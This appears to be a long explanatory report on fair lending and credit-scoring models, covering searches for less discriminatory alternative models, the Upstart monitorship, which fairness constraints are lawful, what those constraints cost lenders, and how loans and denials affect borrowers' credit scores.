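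A lender can instead train many candidate models, varying the random seed, the training sample, the set of variables or the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree). It discards those that predict too poorly and picks the remaining model with the smallest disparity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes comparing different families of models as a minimum search that requires less work, and tests the idea on mortgage disclosure data.

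The third method builds the disparity into training. An ordinary model minimizes its prediction error, while a penalized one minimizes

prediction error + weight × disparity

The weight sets how much accuracy the lender will give up. Model 2's gap is 12 points smaller than Model 1's. If Model 2 earned 3,000 less, a lender would prefer it only if the lender valued each point of that reduction at more than 250.

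In one version of this method, adversarial debiasing, a second model analyzes the disparities in the lender's model and provides feedback that reduces them. In *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, the online lending platform Upstart describes switching from removing variables to this technique. An engineer told Black and colleagues that a related technique had far more effect than drop-one analysis.

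### The least discriminatory simple model

All these methods may miss a better alternative. Gillis and colleagues designed one that can prove there is none, at least among linear models, which approve an applicant when a weighted sum of the inputs is high enough. It solves this problem:

minimize the disparity between groups
subject to FNR ≤ FNR₀ + ε and FPR ≤ FPR₀ + ε

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of creditworthy applicants the model denies. FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the error rates of the lender's current model, and ε is any extra error the lender will accept. The researchers limit both rates because a model with the same overall accuracy could deny fewer good borrowers but approve more bad ones, and the lender could lose money as a result.

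The method gives each applicant in the data a yes-or-no variable that records whether the model makes a mistake about that person. A solver then searches the model's possible weights, ruling out regions that cannot contain a better answer. It reports the smallest disparity it has found and a lower limit on the disparity of any linear model. The search is complete when the two figures are equal. Most other methods replace the counts of mistakes with smooth approximations that are easier to minimize, which can lead a lender to conclude wrongly that no improvement is possible.

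An auditor can run this search without seeing the lender's model, using only the model's error rates and data on suitable applicants. A challenger can use any alternative the solver finds as evidence, and the lender can use a proof that none exists in its defense. Such a proof covers only linear models on one dataset, so a more complex model or a new variable might still do better.

An exact search can be slow. Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits with a one-hour limit on each, and the solver finished 14. Laufer and colleagues prove that, even with full information about the population, finding an alternative is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. They also prove that a lender with the same information can efficiently get as close as it likes to the least discriminatory rule. If the law requires an alternative to be noticeably better than the lender's model, the difficulty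 of finding the best one is a weak reason not to search.

### Do the gains last?

Skeptics say that improvements found in a search may disappear when the model is used on new applicants. The risk is real because the best of many results is partly due to luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 20 points, and the lender tests each on a different sample of 1,000 people from each group. By chance alone, the smallest measured gap would be about 16 points.

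The remedy is to choose the model using one set of data and measure its disparity on another. Laufer and colleagues did this with two public datasets. They took 100 models trained on different random samples of the data or with different random seeds, picked the one with the smallest disparity, and compared it with the average of the 100 on fresh data. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, the chosen model's disparity was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points below the average, depending on the type of model. The chosen random forests, which combine many decision trees, were also slightly more useful than average. On the German Credit dataset, which covers only 1,000 people and had a small disparity to begin with, they found no reliable improvement.

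The model that Laufer and colleagues picked was often not the one with the smallest gap on the fresh data. For random forests on Adult, the chosen model was the best of the 100 only 30% to 37% of the time. On German Credit, the rate was below 2% for every type of model, hardly better than choosing at random. A lender that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues reasonably conclude that the law should not punish lenders for this, since punishment would discourage them from searching.

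Gillis and colleagues' results are less encouraging than their headline figures. They ran 18 audits, covering three datasets, two kinds of starting model and three lending scenarios, and measured the gap between groups in how often the model denied creditworthy people. The model found by the search reduced this gap in all 18 audits on the data used for the search, but in only 15 on fresh data. In one audit of home-equity credit lines, the gap between people with thin credit files and others fell from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3 on the search data, and from 10.2 to 2.3 on fresh data.

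But the new models often exceeded the error limits when the researchers tested them on fresh data. In all 12 audits of the two credit datasets, they approved a larger share of would-be defaulters than the original model did, by 1 to 4 percentage points on the home-equity data and 15 to 41 on German Credit. A lender could fairly reject most of those models as riskier than its own. Both sides in a dispute should therefore test accuracy as well as disparity on data not used in the search.

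### What counts as an alternative?

Fresh data may not be available in court, because both sides may already have seen all the records. Laufer and colleagues show why this matters with an absurd rule that approves every past borrower who repaid, denies every past borrower who defaulted and approves every new applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the lender's old data and has no disparity on its new applicants, so it appears better than almost any real model, but no lender could use it. A very flexible model can come close to such a rule by memorizing its training data.

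They therefore define an LDA by its expected performance. An alternative must be "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the lender's model and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. When both models are of the same type, a court can usually compare their measured results. If a challenger offers a complex neural network against the lender's simple logistic regression, the court must also ask whether the network has merely fitted the old data more closely, and the definition gives no formula for answering that.

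The court must also decide which data to use when comparing models. Suppose Model 1 and Model 2 had the same gap in the lender's development data, and the lender chose Model 1. A year later, records of actual applicants show that Model 2's gap would have been 12 points smaller. A challenger can use those records to present Model 2 as an alternative, even though the lender could not have known about the difference when it chose Model 1.

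Laufer and colleagues argue that a court should use only the data available before the model was deployed when judging the lender's past conduct, but all the data available to it when deciding what the lender should do next. They do not resolve the tension between these aims, but a court could treat them separately by declining to blame the lender for choosing Model 1 while ordering it to switch models.

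*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines an LDA differently, requiring the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group separately. Model 2 would fail this test because it makes more mistakes about group A than Model 1 does. The paper also develops a statistical test of whether the data contradict the assumption that no LDA exists. If they don't, the lender has only weak evidence that no LDA exists, because the sample may be too small to reveal one.

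### When to stop

A lender can always train one more model, so skeptics worry that a duty to search has no end. A financial services blog quoted by Hays and colleagues complained that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Hays and colleagues answer with a rule for stopping:

1. Fix the cost of training one more model, c, and the value of reducing the disparity by one unit, b. The search is worth continuing while the expected reduction from one more model is greater than c/b.
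2. Train a model by a randomized procedure, discard it if it is not accurate enough, and measure its disparity on test data. Keep a record of the smallest disparity so far, u.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the expected reduction from one more model. This is the chance that the next model will beat the record, multiplied by the average improvement if it does.
4. Stop when that limit falls below c/b, and use the record model. Otherwise, return to step 2.

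The difficulty is in step 3, because nobody knows how the disparities of future models will vary. After t models, where t is at least 2, the researchers show that the chance of beating the record is no more than

1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

This limit holds throughout the search with probability 1 − δ, so the lender can check after every model without weakening the guarantee. To be as cautious as possible about the size of the improvement, the lender can assume that any better model would have no disparity. The expected reduction is then at most u times the expression above.

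Suppose the best gap the invented lender has found is 14 points and does not improve, and δ is 5%.

| Models trained | Highest chance of beating the record | Highest expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 7.4% | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.14 points |

If another model costs 20 and the lender values a one-point reduction in the gap at 40, c/b is half a point and the lender can stop after 234 models. If the lender could also safely assume that, among models with small gaps, better ones are no more common than worse ones, the expected improvement would halve and it could stop after 104.

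Hays and colleagues tested the rule on three public datasets, which covered New York mortgage applications, income and employment. They trained about 4 million models on samples of 3,000 people, which let them compare the rule's limit with the true expected reduction. In every case, the true expected reduction from each new model had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models. In several cases, it fell that low after fewer than 10.

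A lender following the rule would usually have trained tens of models too many, because the limit is conservative. The excess was larger for logistic regression and for the mortgage data. The mortgage models predicted whether a loan was made, not whether the borrower repaid, so 60 is not a safe figure for a real credit model.

Computing cost is a weak reason to stop the search early when the models are this small. The researchers estimate that training all 4 million models on rented computers would cost about $165. Lenders' costs would be higher because they use far larger datasets and their staff must validate any model they adopt.

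The certificate covers only the training procedure that the lender chose. It cannot rule out a better model that uses different variables, predicts a different outcome or comes from a procedure that learns from earlier attempts. It does not solve the problem of missing outcomes for denied applicants. It also assumes that chance makes later record-setting models look better than they are by at least as much as it does earlier ones.

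The lender also chooses how much to value a smaller disparity, and a lender that sets this value low enough can stop searching almost at once. But the rule makes that choice visible. If the hypothetical lender followed the rule and stopped after 100 models, it must have valued a one-point reduction at less than 20, and a regulator could ask why.

### How lenders search in practice

The lenders in Black and colleagues' study mostly used simpler methods. Most interviewees who discussed the search described drop-one analysis as the main method. A former regulator said that companies generally did no more than drop or change variables. A few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one that performed within 1% to 2% of the original.

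Other firms accepted no loss of performance. One vendor described modelers who would reject an alternative with a KS of 0.49 because the original had 0.50. The vendor objected that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it. If a loss that small does not matter for the safety of the business, it is hard to see why it should rule out a fairer model. A lender could reply that a model that starts with lower performance will also decline with age, so the two losses would add up.

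Compliance staff who find a less discriminatory model usually cannot make the firm adopt it. An engineer explained that executives may reject the staff's advice and accept the legal risk. Even when everyone wants to reduce disparities, narrowing the gap for one group can widen the gap for another, and lenders have to consider several protected characteristics at once.

Keeping data on race and sex from modelers also makes it harder to search for a less discriminatory model. At some firms the modelers cannot see the test results either, and one engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Participants said this separation had worked for small models but was slow and ineffective for complex ones. Some firms now let one team build the most accurate model first and then test it for disparities.

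As with other fair lending work, firms searched mainly because regulators might examine them. A lawyer said the regulators expected the firm to search for alternatives and document the work. The prospect of an examination also encouraged searches that were mainly for show. One engineer said many institutions wanted "a credible performance" to satisfy the regulator rather than a better model. Another institution often did not test conventional models, because its lawyers were confident they could justify using them as standard practice.

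The study did not include small institutions or state regulators, and participants may have described their firms too favorably. If examinations were the main motive for seeking less discriminatory models, lenders probably have less reason to do so now that federal examiners have stopped asking about unequal effects.

### Does the search itself use race?

The CFPB's objection to racial balancing could also apply to a lender that chooses between models by their effect on group B. Some lenders worry about this, including the firm that limits how often its modelers can run an automatic bias test.

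The objection is weaker when the lender only chooses among finished models. Model 1 and Model 2 use the same variables, and race played no part in training either one. The lender will judge every applicant by the same formula, whichever model it picks. Several participants in Black and colleagues' study said their firms were comfortable with this kind of choice. One said the legal team had approved a search that used group data only to measure the results of each attempt.

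A penalty during training deserves more scrutiny because it can lead a model to use a proxy. Suppose that, within each group, the invented lender's two districts have the same mix of risk bands. A model trained to reduce the gap could approve high-band applicants in South and deny them in North. That would add 20 approvals from group A and 240 from group B, turn the 20-point gap into a 2-point lead for group B, and cost the lender 52,000. High-band applicants default at 40% in both districts, so the model would be using the address to favor people who are probably from group B.

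A strict limit on lost profit would prevent most of this. If the lender accepted a loss of at most 2% of profit, it could approve only 17 of those 260 people. It should also check whether each variable that gained influence helps predict default within each group. The district would fail that check, while a better measure of income would probably pass.

### The Upstart dispute

The most detailed public record of a search comes from Upstart. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center feared that Upstart's use of applicants' education would disadvantage people of color. Their concerns led to the December 2020 agreement under which Relman Colfax monitored the company. Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and used graduates' average incomes instead. It adjusted the figures so that colleges where at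 least 80% of students belonged to one racial group would have the same average as other colleges.

Upstart's monitor, Relman Colfax, found no evidence that individual variables were acting as close proxies for race or sex, but the approval gap for Black applicants was large enough to require a search for a less discriminatory model. Relman Colfax tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and tuned the model's hyperparameters. It would recommend an alternative only if that model did not perform meaningfully worse, create a significant new disparity for another group or significantly worsen an existing one. It identified an alternative that would probably have met its performance standard and reduced the disparity, but Upstart updated its model before Relman Colfax finished the analysis. Relman Colfax therefore recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions.

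Upstart accepted most of this but disagreed about when an alternative performs well enough. Suppose its current model has an accuracy score of 70.0, with a likely range of 69.0 to 71.0 because future performance is uncertain, and an alternative scores 69.4. The monitor would accept the alternative because its score falls within that range. Upstart would instead estimate the difference between the two scores. Both models are evaluated on the same borrowers, so an unlucky run of defaults lowers both scores, and the difference is much more certain than either score alone. If the alternative's score were likely to be 0.4 to 0.8 lower, Upstart would conclude that the alternative was worse.

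Upstart's method tests whether the alternative model is less accurate, while the monitor's is meant to test whether the difference would matter in practice. Upstart argued that even small losses of accuracy matter because it depends on banks and investors to fund loans, and they care a great deal about accuracy. In its final report, in March 2024, Relman Colfax was not persuaded, but it acknowledged that a court might agree with Upstart. It warned that if an alternative has to match the original exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one, however elaborate their testing.

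The legal wording is consistent with both positions. Under a passage in Regulation B's commentary that the CFPB deleted in 2026, the test was whether the lender could reasonably achieve its aim "as well" by less discriminatory means. Some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", a phrase that HUD declined to adopt in its 2013 rule.

Upstart is right that a direct comparison is the better way to detect a difference, but with enough data, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. Similarly, to the extent that the monitor's range reflects limited data, a lender with more records will have a narrower range and can reject alternatives that a smaller lender would have to accept. Neither method directly shows how much money the lender would lose. The monitor tried to estimate the effects on business results and consumers, but described its findings as mixed.

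The two sides ended the monitorship without agreeing on this point. Upstart did adopt the monitor's threshold, so it now searches for alternatives whenever a group's adverse impact ratio is below 0.90. Because of the operating costs, it said it would use adversarial debiasing only when the ratio was below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would normally rely on a more traditional search. Relman Colfax recommended using adversarial debiasing in both ranges if it proved effective.

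## What fairness constraints cost lenders and borrowers

When a lender searches for a less discriminatory model, it chooses among models that already perform well enough for it. Under a fairness constraint, the lender must instead meet a fixed level of equality between groups and earns what it can within that limit. The constraint can reduce the lender's profit, exclude applicants it would otherwise have approved, or harm people by giving them loans they cannot repay.

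### Three places to add a constraint

A lender can change the training data, the training itself or the decisions that follow. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann tested methods of all three kinds in *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021).

Reweighing changes the data so that repayment looks unrelated to group membership. It weights each past borrower according to their combination of group and outcome, such as group B and repaid. The weight is the share of borrowers that combination would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by its actual share. Suppose the invented lender knew which of its 2,000 applicants would repay. Half are in group B and 84.5% of all applicants would repay, so repayers from group B would make up 42.25% of the total if group and repayment were unrelated. They actually make up 40.25%, so each gets a weight of 1.05. Defaulters from group B get 0.79. Reweighing doesn't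 guarantee that any decision will change. Here, retraining on the weighted data would lower the high band's estimated risk only from 40% to 38%, so the lender would still deny everyone in it.

A constraint in training guarantees a result, at least on the training data. The developer solves this problem:

minimize prediction error
subject to min(m_A, m_B) / max(m_A, m_B) ≥ σ

Here m is the rate the lender wants to equalize, measured for each group, and σ sets how equal the rates must be. A σ of 1 requires full equality. If m is the approval rate, a σ of 0.8 reproduces the four-fifths rule. Developers can also add a penalty that discourages a disparity without setting a limit on it.

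The third option changes the model's decisions but not the model, usually by giving each group its own cut-off. In a variant called reject option classification, when the model is least certain about applicants, the lender approves those from the protected group and denies the rest.

| Method | Uses group membership in training | Uses it to decide on an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Yes | No |
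| Disparate impact remover | Yes | Yes |
| Constraint or penalty in training | Yes | No |
| Separate cut-offs | Only to set the cut-offs | Yes |
| Reject option classification | Only to set the range of uncertainty | Yes |

The disparate impact remover adjusts each variable until it has the same distribution in every group. If a woman has the median income for women, for example, the method replaces her income with the median for all applicants. The lender must know a new applicant's sex to make that adjustment.

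### Which methods are lawful in the United States

Setting separate cut-offs by race or sex is disparate treatment, and the same objection applies to every method with a "yes" in the last column. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that changing decisions is easiest to install because it needs only the model's scores, while adding a constraint in training means replacing the scorecard. American lenders therefore cannot use the most convenient methods for race or sex.

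The law is less clear about methods that use group membership only in training. The argument for allowing them is that the finished model applies one formula to everyone. Under disparate impact law, lenders are also expected to compare policies by their effects on each group, which requires group data.

The argument against them is that the lender gave some variables more weight because of which applicants those variables favor. The CFPB's objection to racial balancing applies to this choice, and its 2026 rule covers neutral criteria that a lender designs to advantage people because of a protected characteristic. A model that favored high-band applicants from South, like the one in the previous section, would be hard to defend under that wording.

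Black and colleagues found that many firms interpret the ban on disparate treatment to mean that protected information should play no part in developing a model. They disagree with this reading but leave the legal argument to other work. Most of their participants thought newer methods were necessary to reduce disparities in complex models, but an outside vendor said regulators "haven't fully signed off" on many of these methods.

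### What equal approval rates cost the invented lender

The hypothetical lender approves 90% of group A and 70% of group B and expects a profit of 170,000. It can raise group B's approval rate to 90% by approving 200 of the group's high-band applicants, but it would lose an average of 200 on each, which reduces its profit by 40,000, or 24%. It can instead lower group A's rate to 70% by denying 200 middle-band applicants. Those loans would have earned 50 each, so this reduces profit by only 10,000, but it helps nobody in group B.

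The table gives the cost of three targets. In the last column, the lender draws lots among all high-band applicants, whatever their group.

| Target | Approve more of B's high band | Deny some of A's middle band | Approve high-band applicants by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR of 0.80 | 4,000 | 1,250 | 7,300 |
| AIR of 0.90 | 22,000 | 6,150 | 41,900 |
| AIR of 1.00 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Only the lottery does not use group membership, and it is the most expensive method for every target because the lender also has to approve risky applicants from group A. The ban on disparate treatment can therefore make a given reduction in disparity cost more.

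Equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who would repay, would cost the lender a similar amount. It would lose about 41,800 if it raised group B's rate or 8,100 if it lowered group A's.

Disparate impact law does not require any of these policies if the lender can justify its model and no adequate alternative exists. A lawyer at one bank told Black and colleagues, "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions."

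### Levelling down

Levelling down means reducing a gap by making the better-off group worse off. A lender that cares only about profit will prefer to level down whenever it would lose less money by denying people from the better-off group than by approving more people from the worse-off group. Reducing the gap by one point costs the hypothetical lender 500 if it denies people from group A and 2,000 if it approves more people from group B.

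An examiner cannot tell from the AIR which method a lender used, because it equals 1 whether both groups are approved at 90% or at 70%. The AIR can even improve when approval rates fall for both groups. Suppose the risk bands have the same mix in both districts and the lender stops approving middle-band applicants in North. It would deny another 240 people from group A and 80 from group B. Approval rates would fall to 66% for group A and 62% for group B, profit would fall by 16,000, and the AIR would rise from 0.78 to 0.94. To detect this, an examiner has to compare each group's approval rate with its rate before the change.

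A different goal avoids the problem. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compare narrowing the gap between groups with reducing the denial rate of the worse-off group. They choose each policy by minimizing

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

where λ is the weight on fairness. If unfairness means the gap, a higher λ can reduce approvals in the better-off group. If it means the worse-off group's denial rate, denying more people from the other group achieves nothing, and the researchers prove that a higher λ never lowers either group's approval rate. In their simulation with American credit scores, the first goal raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700 when λ was near 0.4. The second left it almost unchanged. Both goals lowered the cut-off for Black applicants.

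It is sometimes right to approve fewer applicants from the better-off group. If the invented lender's staff had been waiving the cut-off for high-band applicants from group A, ending the waivers would narrow the gap, remove an unfair advantage and save money. But the 200 middle-band applicants have no such advantage, and 170 of them would have repaid.

### Measured costs

Hardt and colleagues made an early estimate by applying several fairness criteria to 2003 credit scores that the Federal Reserve Board had studied. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 18% of borrowers default, and compared its profit under each criterion with the most it could earn by setting a separate cut-off for each racial group.

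| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The ranking of the criteria is more informative than the percentages. The researchers counted a person as defaulting if they fell 90 days behind on any account, because a higher default rate makes the differences between the criteria easier to see. At the score where 18% of people default on some account, only about 2% default on a new loan. The figures are also based on separate cut-offs by race, so only the first rule in the table would be lawful in the United States.

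Kozodoi and colleagues measured profit per euro lent on seven sets of loan data, each with 1,000 to 307,511 applicants. They compared people under 25 with older people. The table gives average changes from an unconstrained model. The error-rate gap is the average of the gaps in the two rates that equalized odds compares.

| Method | Profit | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover (a penalty in training) | −4.3% | −9.4% |
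| Disparate impact remover | −10.6% | −4.5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | −13.9% | −3.0% |
| Reweighing | −23.0% | −61.2% |
| Reject option classification | −30.7% | −74.6% |
| Equalized odds cut-offs | −59.7% | +11.1% |

The last method is meant to equalize error rates, but on new applicants it widened the gap and lost more than half the profit. The researchers then looked for the best combinations of profit and fairness. Bringing the gap below 0.2 reduced profit by an average of 4.91%, and closing it completely cost more than 35% of profit. They conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at relatively low cost.

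That conclusion depends on accepting 0.2 as reasonable. The invented lender's gap on this measure is 0.21, so it could meet the standard by denying 11 middle-band applicants from group A, at a cost of 550. The researchers also picked the best combinations using the same test data they used to measure them, so the low cost may be partly luck. American law lets a sound scorecard count youth against an applicant, so a lender there would not have to equalize scores between the groups the researchers compared.

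In more recent work, the cost depends on how strongly the lender pursues fairness. When Fang and colleagues penalized unequal effort between rejected women and men, the milder penalty left expected losses broadly stable, while the version with knock-on effects raised them. The lender's risk-adjusted return on capital fell in both cases but stayed positive.

### Why some studies find almost no cost

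Hays and colleagues cite 2021 research in which developers reduced disparities without losing accuracy. The results above seem to contradict this, but the studies differ in several ways.

One difference between studies is the starting model. The invented lender could switch between the two error-prone models in the previous section at no cost, but any change to its original classifier's decisions would cost it money. Studies that start from an ordinary trained model will find more ways to improve fairness at no cost than studies that start from the profit-maximizing policy, as Hardt and colleagues did.

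The cost also depends on the size of the change. Approving an applicant just past the cut-off costs a lender almost nothing, but each riskier applicant costs more. Suppose the default risks of the invented lender's high-band applicants are spread evenly from 20% to 60%, and a better model can rank them. Approving the safest 20 people from group B would raise the AIR to 0.80 at a cost of about 270. Approving the safest 200 would equalize the approval rates and cost about 26,700, which is 100 times as much for 10 times as many people. Researchers could therefore find that fairness is nearly free or that it costs 16% of profit, depending on which change they studied.

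The cost also depends on which fairness criterion is applied. In Hardt and colleagues' example, demographic parity cost the lender more than four times as much as equal opportunity did on the same data.

Studies that measure only accuracy may also miss a loss of profit, because an equally accurate model can make mistakes that cost the lender more. In Kozodoi and colleagues' tests, the disparate impact remover slightly improved the AUC but reduced profit by 10.6%. Reweighing lowered the AUC by 3.2% and profit by 23%.

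### Borrowers who cannot repay

A constraint that makes a lender approve riskier applicants can also hurt those applicants. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a model in which a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. For someone whose chance of repaying is ρ, the expected change after getting a loan is

Δ = ρ × gain from repaying − (1 − ρ) × loss from defaulting

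The average change for a group is the sum of these changes among the people approved, divided by the size of the group. Liu and colleagues prove that equal approval rates and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. If every loan that is profitable for the lender also helps the borrower on average, a lender that maximizes profit without a fairness constraint never lowers a group's average score. Equal approval rates sometimes lower the average where equal opportunity would not.

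In one of their main simulations, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting. A loan then helps the average borrower if the risk of default is below one third. The invented lender's low-band borrowers would gain 64 points on average and its middle-band borrowers 41, but its high-band borrowers would lose 15. Approving 200 high-band applicants from group B, 80 of whom would default, would reduce that group's average gain from 35.6 points to 32.6.

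The argument is weaker when the lender underestimates a group's ability to repay. Liu and colleagues show that fairness criteria then cause a decline under fewer conditions. This applies to the group B applicants with short credit histories in an earlier example, since a constraint that led the lender to approve them would help them and earn the lender money.

Liu and colleagues also suggest the more direct approach of choosing the loans that most improve a group's scores while limiting the lender's loss. In the version of the invented lender with evenly spread risks, applicants with risks between 20% and 33% are unprofitable but would gain from a loan on average. A single cut-off of 33% would add 33 people from group A and 100 from group B without using group membership. It would cost the lender about 8,900 and raise the AIR to 0.86. However, the lender would need a reliable forecast of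 how loans affect borrowers.

### The harm of being denied

Liu and colleagues assume that a denial has no effect on an applicant's credit score. They acknowledge that a denied inquiry may lower the score, but consider the effect small compared with that of a default. But a credit score is a narrow measure of harm. Fang and colleagues argue that denial may deprive people of the money they need to become more creditworthy.

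The next table shows how much the average change in each group's score depends on this assumption. It compares the change if denial has no effect with the change if denial lowers an applicant's score by 50 points, as Valdrighi and colleagues assume in the same simulation.

| Policy | A, no effect | B, no effect | A, denial costs 50 | B, denial costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current cut-off | +50.6 | +35.6 | +45.6 | +20.6 |
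| Approve 200 more from B | +50.6 | +32.6 | +45.6 | +27.6 |
| Deny 200 more from A | +42.4 | +35.6 | +27.4 | +20.6 |

Approving more high-band applicants hurts group B in the first case and helps it in the second. The effect changes from harm to benefit once a denial lowers an applicant's score by more than 15 points. The papers disagree about the size of that drop, but neither estimates it, because neither measures what happens to people after a denial. Levelling down is no better for group B under either assumption.

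Valdrighi and colleagues argue that a fairer policy can eventually benefit the lender too, because some applicants it would otherwise have denied repay, raise their scores, and return as better customers. In simulations with 500,000 applicants, the researchers tried to reduce the denial rate of Black applicants and found that very small weights on fairness (λ) were a poor choice. When repaying raised a borrower's score by 75 points, any λ below about 0.19 could be replaced by a higher one that made the lender or the worse-off group better off in the next round and harmed neither. When the gain was 150 points, the threshold was about 0.27.

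The result is less favorable to lenders than it sounds. The comparison counts only the lender's losses after scores have changed and omits its losses on the first round of loans. It also assumes that people whose scores rise become as likely to repay as others in their group who already had those scores. When the researchers aimed to narrow the gap instead, the lender did best with no weight on fairness, because it lost too much by turning away white applicants, who were 88% of the total.

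They also found that a lender's model can become more accurate because its borrowers are doing worse. In one simulation, credit scores could change only by falling after a default. Approving riskier Black applicants made the model more accurate in the next round, because more of the people it then denied were bad risks. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy has helped anyone.

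### Better data

Better information about applicants may let a lender reduce a disparity and increase its profit at the same time. Suppose bank account records let the invented lender split its high band into two halves, with default rates of 15% and 65%. It would approve the safer half, 50 people from group A and 150 from group B. Approval rates would rise to 95% for group A and 85% for group B, the AIR to 0.89 and profit to 180,000. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting decisions by group only when investing in better data is no longer an option.

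The data must cover the group with the lower approval rate. If the records covered only group A, the lender would approve 50 more people from that group and no more from group B, and the AIR would fall to 0.74.

The nonprofit research center FinRegLab tested data of this kind in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025). The study combined credit files with bank account records and tested its models on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. The table compares models at a conservative cut-off of 3% risk.

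| Model | AUC | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit files only | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression, with bank account data | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| Machine learning, credit files only | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| Machine learning, with bank account data | 0.885 | 68.2% |

Switching to machine learning also lowered the approval rate for defaulters by at least 9%. Performance improved for every racial, income and credit-history group the researchers examined. At the higher cut-offs that subprime lenders use, approvals rose less or fell, but the models screened out more of the people who later defaulted.

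Most of the improvement came from the method, not the new data. This result may understate the benefit of bank records, because the sample contained few people with little or no credit history, whom the researchers expect to benefit most. The study did not impose a fairness constraint, and an improvement for every group does not necessarily narrow the gap between groups. If both of the invented lender's approval rates rose by 3 percentage points, its AIR would increase only from 0.778 to 0.785. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, two large lenders, funded the study.

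FinRegLab (2025) studied more than 38,000 loans by two online lenders and reported similar benefits for small businesses. Cash-flow data helped most with new and financially constrained firms.

Researchers disagree about whether fairness constraints encourage lenders to seek better data. Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity does, because the lender bears the cost of its own uncertainty. Fang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Fu and others, which found that requiring equal outcomes can weaken a firm's incentive to invest in accuracy and leave everyone worse off, including the protected group.

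Both can be right, because they concern different criteria. With no fairness constraint, perfect predictions would raise the invented lender's profit by 168,000. If the lender had to equalize approval rates and did so as cheaply as possible, the gain would be only 162,000, because it would still have to turn away some people it knew would repay. Under equal opportunity, the gain would be about 176,000, because a lender that approves everyone who will repay meets that criterion at no cost.
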